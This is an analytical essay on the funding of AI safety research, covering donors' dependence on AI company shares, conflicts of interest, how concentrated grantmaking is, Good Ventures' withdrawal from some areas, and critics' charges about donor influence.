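If 90 per cent of the donor's wealth is in AI shares and those shares fall by 80 per cent, the donor keeps 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of the original wealth. That leaves $4.37 million, from which the donor gives the lab $437,000 a year. The lab has to take almost $94,000 a month from its savings, which last about 11 months. With only 20 per cent in AI shares, the donor would keep 84 per cent of the original wealth, and the lab's savings would last more than four years.

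If the donor had given the lab shares and the lab had kept its reserve in them, the $1,040,000 would have shrunk to $208,000, enough for about two months of the same shortfall. A lab can avoid this by selling donated shares immediately. A donor can help by paying a three-year grant in advance, because money already in the lab's bank account doesn't fall with the market.

Having several donors usually protects a lab's funding, but less so if they all own shares in the same company. Suppose a lab has three donors, each with a 20 per cent chance of having to stop giving next year. If those chances are independent, the lab has a 0.8 per cent chance (0.2³) of losing all three. If all three donors depend on the same share price, the chance is close to 20 per cent.

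Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, worries mainly that a crash in AI shares would take away most of the effective altruism movement's funding at once, just when each remaining dollar would be worth most. In *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026), he notes that semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in July 2026. He also cites a study by Hendrik Bessembinder of about 26,000 US company shares since 1926, most of which earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt. Lewars advises donors to sell some of their AI shares and spread the money. He discloses that he runs a fund that could receive some of it, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

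Donors who sell early can miss later gains. When Anthropic gave its staff a chance to sell in April, so many kept their shares that buyers couldn't get all they wanted. Those who waited have done very well so far, and charities will benefit if they keep their promises. Waiting also has a tax advantage, because donors can give away shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the gain. If a crash came because AI progress had slowed, some safety research would be less urgent. But a crash could just as well follow a serious accident or a price war, leaving charity-funded labs with less money while the danger was as great as before.

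The fall would at least be less damaging than the collapse of FTX in one respect, since nobody is likely to demand that a charity return an honest gift when the donor's remaining shares lose value. A lab that saves during the good years can keep that money, as MIRI did with what it received in 2021.

### Whether the money can be independent

Even donors who plan to give everything away can have a conflict of interest. If a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 1 per cent, the founders' pledge would be worth about $1.1 billion less. A founder could sincerely believe that losing those donations would do more harm than the report did good. A lab's director, knowing where next year's money comes from, might choose a less awkward project without anyone threatening the lab.

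Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on how highly investors value those companies. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and asked Berger about the impression that it is the "Anthropic Foundation". Berger denied this and said his organisation doesn't have the same personal stake as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He expects new donors to follow his organisation's advice well under half the time.

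His better argument is that somebody has to pay for this work. Government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and few people want the companies to regulate themselves. He cites Redwood's part in investigating OpenAI's agents as an example of what charitable money can build before governments are ready.

Defenders of the current arrangements can point out that Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from their Anthropic shares. That removes the motive of personal gain, but not the more respectable temptation to protect a large charitable fund. Selling the shares and buying assets unrelated to AI would remove both. It would also protect the labs' funding if AI share prices crashed, so the case for selling seems strong even for donors who are sure of their own impartiality.

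Shareholders can also give through an intermediary, such as a fund whose staff choose the grants, so that they don't decide which lab gets paid. But the fund will also want the donor's next gift, so the pressure may just move from the lab to the fund. Reich, who is generally critical of large philanthropists, recommends organisations like Coefficient Giving to the new AI donors for a different reason. He finds that rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money while they are alive and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three by themselves. An intermediary can supply the staff they don't want to employ.

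The labs have also criticised AI companies. The investigation of OpenAI is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's shareholders lose little when a rival is embarrassed. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI is stronger evidence, because if MIRI's campaign against superintelligence succeeded, it would presumably ruin the value of the Anthropic shares that he and Tuna had set aside for charity. The couple also fund policy advocacy and lobbying to influence both companies. A harsh report on Anthropic by a lab that Anthropic's founders had helped to fund would be stronger evidence still.

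Even METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees may not keep out money from AI company shares. Suppose one of Anthropic's founders gives $1 billion to Coefficient Giving, and its staff later decide to give some of it to METR. The grant would arguably satisfy the rule because the founder did not choose METR, even though the money came from Anthropic shares.

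## How far donors steer the research: the evidence and the dispute

Most of the money for AI safety still passes through one organisation. The table gives rough estimates in millions of dollars, based mostly on funders' grant lists and public statements up to mid-2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number of grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 226 | 1,000 |
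| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | 60 | Unknown | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 89 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | 30 | Unknown | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 27 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Manifund | 6 | 234 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0 | 250 |
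| Lightcone Commons, a new grant process | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact, a training charity | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | | 1,780 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | | 56% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the results. Four equal funders would score 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and dividing 1 by that score gives 4, the number of funders. The same calculation for the shares in the table gives 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. Funding in 2025 was slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each paid half.

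Several of these figures are guesses. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $1 billion, and the $250 million in the table is an estimate of how much of that will go to AI safety. Without that $250 million, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be 65 per cent. Longview's figure is right only if Longview gives as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, but leaving out the four smallest funders with any overlap would change Coefficient Giving's share by less than three percentage points in either year. A bigger limitation is that the table includes policy and training as well as research, and leaves out governments, most individual donors and the AI companies' own safety teams.

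The concentration of funding also depends on how much money a recipient needs. Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving in 2025, but its grants averaged about $26,000, compared with about $390,000 for SFF and $1.8 million for Coefficient Giving. A researcher who needs a few months' salary has several possible funders, while a lab that needs $5 million a year has very few.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology culture researcher and critic of these donors, has mapped the money behind groups that warn about AI. Her October 2026 map covers $2.879 billion. About 71 per cent of it, or roughly $2 billion, is from Coefficient Giving, close to the 2025 share in the table. Published counts suggest that Coefficient Giving had given only about $700 million to $900 million to AI safety by the end of 2025, so more than half of that $2 billion is presumably money promised or expected for 2026,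 or grants that other counts leave out.

Coefficient Giving's influence extends beyond its own money. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes how it began to work seriously for other donors as Good Ventures approached its intended level of spending. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff write that they now advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which could give billions. So a field can gain new donors and still rely on the same people's judgment, although Berger doesn't expect the donors to follow that judgment most of the time.

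Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are perhaps only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. If they gave away all of the $1.78 billion expected for 2026, each would be responsible for $30 million to $59 million on average.

### Choosing whom to fund

A donor can change a field without asking anyone to change what they study. Suppose 20 groups want to start work, ten on theory and ten on experiments, and a donor who prefers theory funds eight of the theory groups and two of the experimental ones. Four-fifths of the new research is then theoretical, though none of the funded groups changed its plans.

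Grantmakers' preferences partly reflect what they understand and whom they know. Judging by public profiles, none of the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, SFF or the Long-Term Future Fund had previously awarded grants at a conventional foundation. Most came from AI safety research or effective altruist organisations. That background helps them understand technical proposals, but it also means they have often worked with the applicants or the applicants' friends.

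But a shortage of staff can limit grants, as donors' preferences do. One critic guessed that Open Philanthropy employed about one full-time grantmaker for the subject. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, replied that a shortage of staff had indeed held back those grants for a year or two. Some labs may therefore have gone unfunded because nobody at Open Philanthropy had time to read about them. Favaloro added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

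Some people in the movement think funders should address this by publishing their scoring criteria. Several counties in the western United States score programmes for homeless people against published criteria. A rehousing project could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants can see why they lost, and a grantmaker who favours a friend has to record a false score.

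This would be harder to do for research, and hardest for theory. In 2016, a count of published papers would have earned MIRI little credit for logical induction, which was still confidential, and few people could have judged its quality. Applicants would still learn from published criteria how much weight a funder gives to a recommendation from someone it knows, which was considerable for Timaeus's first grant.

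### Naming topics and changing proposals

In 2025, Open Philanthropy openly tried to name what researchers should study by publishing a list of 21 topics, although most of them followed existing work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invited founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

Grantmakers have more influence over what people propose when they seek those people out. Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes headhunting founders as part of the job. Coefficient Giving closed a public call for proposals to give its staff more time for strategy and headhunting, which take far more work per dollar, though it said it would have preferred to do both. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly describes grantmakers seeking out work and setting up new projects to fill gaps. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient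 Giving, where the guide's author used to work.

A funder that decides an organisation should exist and then finds someone to run it has plainly influenced the research. How much influence it has when it only asks a lab to make bigger plans is less clear. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers have encouraged strong grantees to plan for more computing and higher salaries. One of those grantees, Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had received over the previous four. Some of the money will pay for a new programme on the economics of AI. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

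A bigger budget can change what a lab studies even if nobody discusses what it should study. A theory group that can suddenly afford large experiments will hire people to run them, and those people will want to keep running experiments.

Funders can also discourage work. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers often publish. He helped build SFF's grant process and another called Lightspeed Grants, partly to bring in more donors. In the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, he recalled that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund this work and had repeatedly given him the impression that it was a waste of time. His evidence was mostly remarks in conversation, and he was a disappointed applicant. Another reader thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, who was already supplying the grant money, to pay for the process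 too. Habryka accepted that this was not a crazy view, but said the discouragement had done more damage than the lack of money.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people with an interest in the matter, and no large survey of researchers or study of their publications seems to have measured how grants change what they work on. A good study would compare applicants who narrowly succeeded with applicants who narrowly failed, because people with grants and people without them probably differed to begin with. If 60 out of 100 successful applicants were working on interpretability two years later, and so were 50 out of 100 unsuccessful ones, the grants would account for only about ten of the 60.

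### Good Ventures withdraws

The evidence is better for what happens when a donor leaves. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some areas, which together made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly grants and less than 10 per cent of any one programme, and that it would not take on new causes for the time being. It said that it had expanded into more subjects than its leaders had time and energy for, and that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. It also acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

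Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Readers who tried to compile one named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and research on digital minds (whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally). Lightcone also could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy.

The cut was small for Good Ventures but large for some of its grantees. Good Ventures had funded much of the work that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had done on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. According to a reply to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to pay for the insect work until the end of 2026. A few months later, other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had found some replacement money for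 research on digital minds, but no long-term commitments.

Moskovitz told Habryka that he could not avoid responsibility for what his grantees did, and that he had disagreed with the results too often to trust grantmakers by default, including Open Philanthropy's. Each unusual cause also caused him stress and used up his attention and political influence, which were scarcer than his money. He had put up with this for a long time before it became too much. He considered digital minds a legitimate subject, but hoped that another donor would pay for it and deal with the arguments it caused.

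Much of the disagreement was about the rationalists, a community centred on LessWrong that overlaps with effective altruism and tries to judge ideas regardless of how respectable they are. Moskovitz thought this habit made room for fringe opinions. He wrote that he didn't "want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm. Habryka replied that he wanted a donor to judge his work by its effect on the risks from AI. He called the new policy a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions, and warned that nobody could study a subject as complicated as AI risk if some conclusions were forbidden.

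Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in funding research on digital minds, but Moskovitz, whose money they were spending, said no. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a donor's preferences can determine what gets studied. Moskovitz also acknowledged that his decisions seemed to have had a chilling effect on people who still had funding, which he had not intended and offered to reduce if he could. Such an effect is hard to measure because it consists mainly of proposals that people decide not to write.

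Good Ventures later reversed part of its withdrawal. By October 2025 it was willing to support work on digital minds again, and to consider a wider range of policy work on the political right. In 2026 Moskovitz was among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a grant process that Habryka had announced. It uses SFF's method but runs four times a year. Readers did not identify interpretability or alignment theory among the areas Good Ventures had left, so the labs that depend on Coefficient Giving have not yet lost funding in the same way. But Berger said at the time of the withdrawal that relying so heavily on one funder was a "structural risk", above all for work on global catastrophes. FAR.AI or Resolution would find it far harder to replace such a donor than Rethink Priorities did.

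### The charge of an organised campaign

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that public distrust of AI was not spontaneous. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on earlier research by Weiss-Blatt, who had found hundreds of groups favouring strict regulation or a moratorium on advanced AI. She traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who together had given more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, which she said was by far the largest donor, objected to the charge.

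The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group, later published much larger numbers, claiming that a network centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and had $37.8 billion more in public pledges. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article about the claim and calls the article deceptive. The $5.9 billion is certainly a poor measure of spending on AI. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, according to Stan, and about half of its $2 billion for 2026 is for global health charities recommended by GiveWell. The Bull Moose Project's own figure for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations is $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

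Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, and this is clear even without her larger totals. But tracing a group's funding only shows who paid for its staff. It doesn't explain why members of the public agree with the group. The donors' aims also don't fit the charge that they wanted to turn the public against AI very well. Tuna and Moskovitz helped finance both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, an industry that she thinks US regulators nearly ended after early accidents. She argues that more thoughtful rules at the start might have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

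The charge also applies less to most of the labs described here. MIRI is an exception, because it now campaigns for a halt. But a paper on the average output of random networks has little to do with influencing voters, and Redwood's research on containing untrustworthy models would be useful only if companies kept building them.

### The academic critics

Academic critics are more concerned with shared beliefs than with a campaign. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk had formed a community that sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prizes, and whose moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other. On this view, donors don't need to tell anyone what to study, because they have helped to pay for the places where people learn what is worth studying. Timnit Gebru and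 Émile Torres went further the same year, tracing the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics and arguing that talk of safety helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they do now.

The funding gives Ahmed's argument some support. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on whether to enter the field. These donors also fund some university and government research. Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley about $11 million over five years, or about $2.2 million a year, when the center's yearly budget was around $3 million.

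Donors can answer that they paid for this work because hardly anyone else would. Worldwide spending on AI safety was probably about $9 million in 2017. The NSF had, then as now, about $1 billion a year for computer science alone, and could have built up the field without these donors. Most of the money also did not come at the expense of research on the present harms of AI, because Moskovitz and Tuna would otherwise more likely have spent it on malaria or farm animals.

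That answer works better for money than for people's time. A talented student who takes a fellowship in alignment is not studying discrimination by hiring software, and a politician who listens to one group of experts has less time for another. Whether this makes society worse off depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The two sides disagree about that likelihood, and donation figures can't settle it.

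Defenders of the donors also point out that the grantees disagree, sometimes sharply. EleutherAI published powerful models while MIRI kept its research private. Habryka has accepted Open Philanthropy's money and still thinks that its grants, taken together, are bad for the world. Resolution's agent foundations team thinks that delaying superintelligence generally matters more than the research its funder pays for. These disagreements make it hard to believe that anyone is directing the grantees. They are a weaker reply to Ahmed and colleagues, because most of these people still assume that AI could cause a catastrophe, and someone who thought the idea was absurd would be unlikely to apply for funding.

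### Insiders who fear one funder's taste

People who accept that assumption complain instead that one funder's mistakes become the whole field's mistakes. If ten independent donors each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a good idea, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Real donors read the same forums and ask the same advisers, so the chance that all ten overlook it would be much higher than that, but probably still lower than with one donor.

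Donors may also have to cut back at the same time if AI investments lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the employees of AI companies, have much of their wealth invested in AI. Funders are also connected through their staff. The OpenAI Foundation hired one of Berger's colleagues to run its disease prevention work, and it exchanges information with Berger's organisation.

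Something similar has happened in policy. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups can absorb the money about to come from AI companies' employees, and he complains that they mostly follow one strategy. When two members of Congress proposed applying the strictest state rules on advanced AI nationwide in return for overriding many other state laws, prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this colours his view. He blames the lack of alternatives more than the groups themselves, which grow, as research labs can, by building the contacts and track records that help them raise more money.

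Having many donors also has a drawback. In the argument over Good Ventures, one participant said that a single cautious funder can limit support for projects that embarrass everyone else, and that FTX's money had quickly reached several such projects. Moskovitz still agreed with Habryka that the field needed more donors. He had thought it was getting them when FTX appeared, and said he became preoccupied with the problem again after FTX collapsed.

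Moskovitz has no duty to fund research he doesn't believe in, and the field would have been much smaller without his money. But a donor who has supplied most of a field's income for years has also influenced which other funders exist and whether anyone is ready to take over when he loses interest. If Habryka's account is accurate, Open Philanthropy missed a fairly cheap chance to reduce the danger Berger later warned about.

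### Do toy models and interpretability owe their place to donors?

Donors are only part of the reason researchers study interpretability. The paper that made superposition famous came mostly from Anthropic, a company. By 2023 the leading AI companies were spending about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, though this estimate is based on guesses about staff numbers and could be wrong by half. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety that year. Companies have practical reasons to learn why a model fails, and they would probably have studied this without encouragement from charities.

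Anthropic is an imperfect comparison because Moskovitz and FTX's executives were among its early investors, and investors who cared about safety may have influenced its early choice of research. But it has since raised far more from ordinary investors and has kept its interpretability team. Redwood, by contrast, depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, yet it gave up most of its interpretability work within about two years. If the donor's preferences had been what kept labs working on interpretability, Redwood would have been one of the last to leave it.

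Donors made more difference to alignment theory, where they paid for dozens of people to work full-time on ideas that mostly came before the money. MIRI is older than Open Philanthropy, and singular learning theory began as a branch of statistics. Companies have had little reason to fund work that may take ten years to produce anything they can use. Without donors, Murfet could have continued with a few students in Melbourne, but several of the people who studied ideal reasoners at MIRI would probably have needed other jobs.

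Researchers may study toy models more because grants are small than because anyone prefers them. Manifund's average grant of $26,000 pays for a couple of months' work and a little computing, which is enough to train little more than very small networks. A donor giving grants of that size would have funded a lot of toy models even with no opinion about superposition. Open Philanthropy, which could afford much larger grants, did not especially favour toy models in its 2025 call.

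The recent increase in funding makes it possible to test this, because Coefficient Giving is now urging labs to ask for bigger computing budgets. If labs move to large models as soon as they can afford to, many of them were probably studying small ones to save money. Labs that still choose toy models when they have $10 million for computing presumably think those models raise the best questions.
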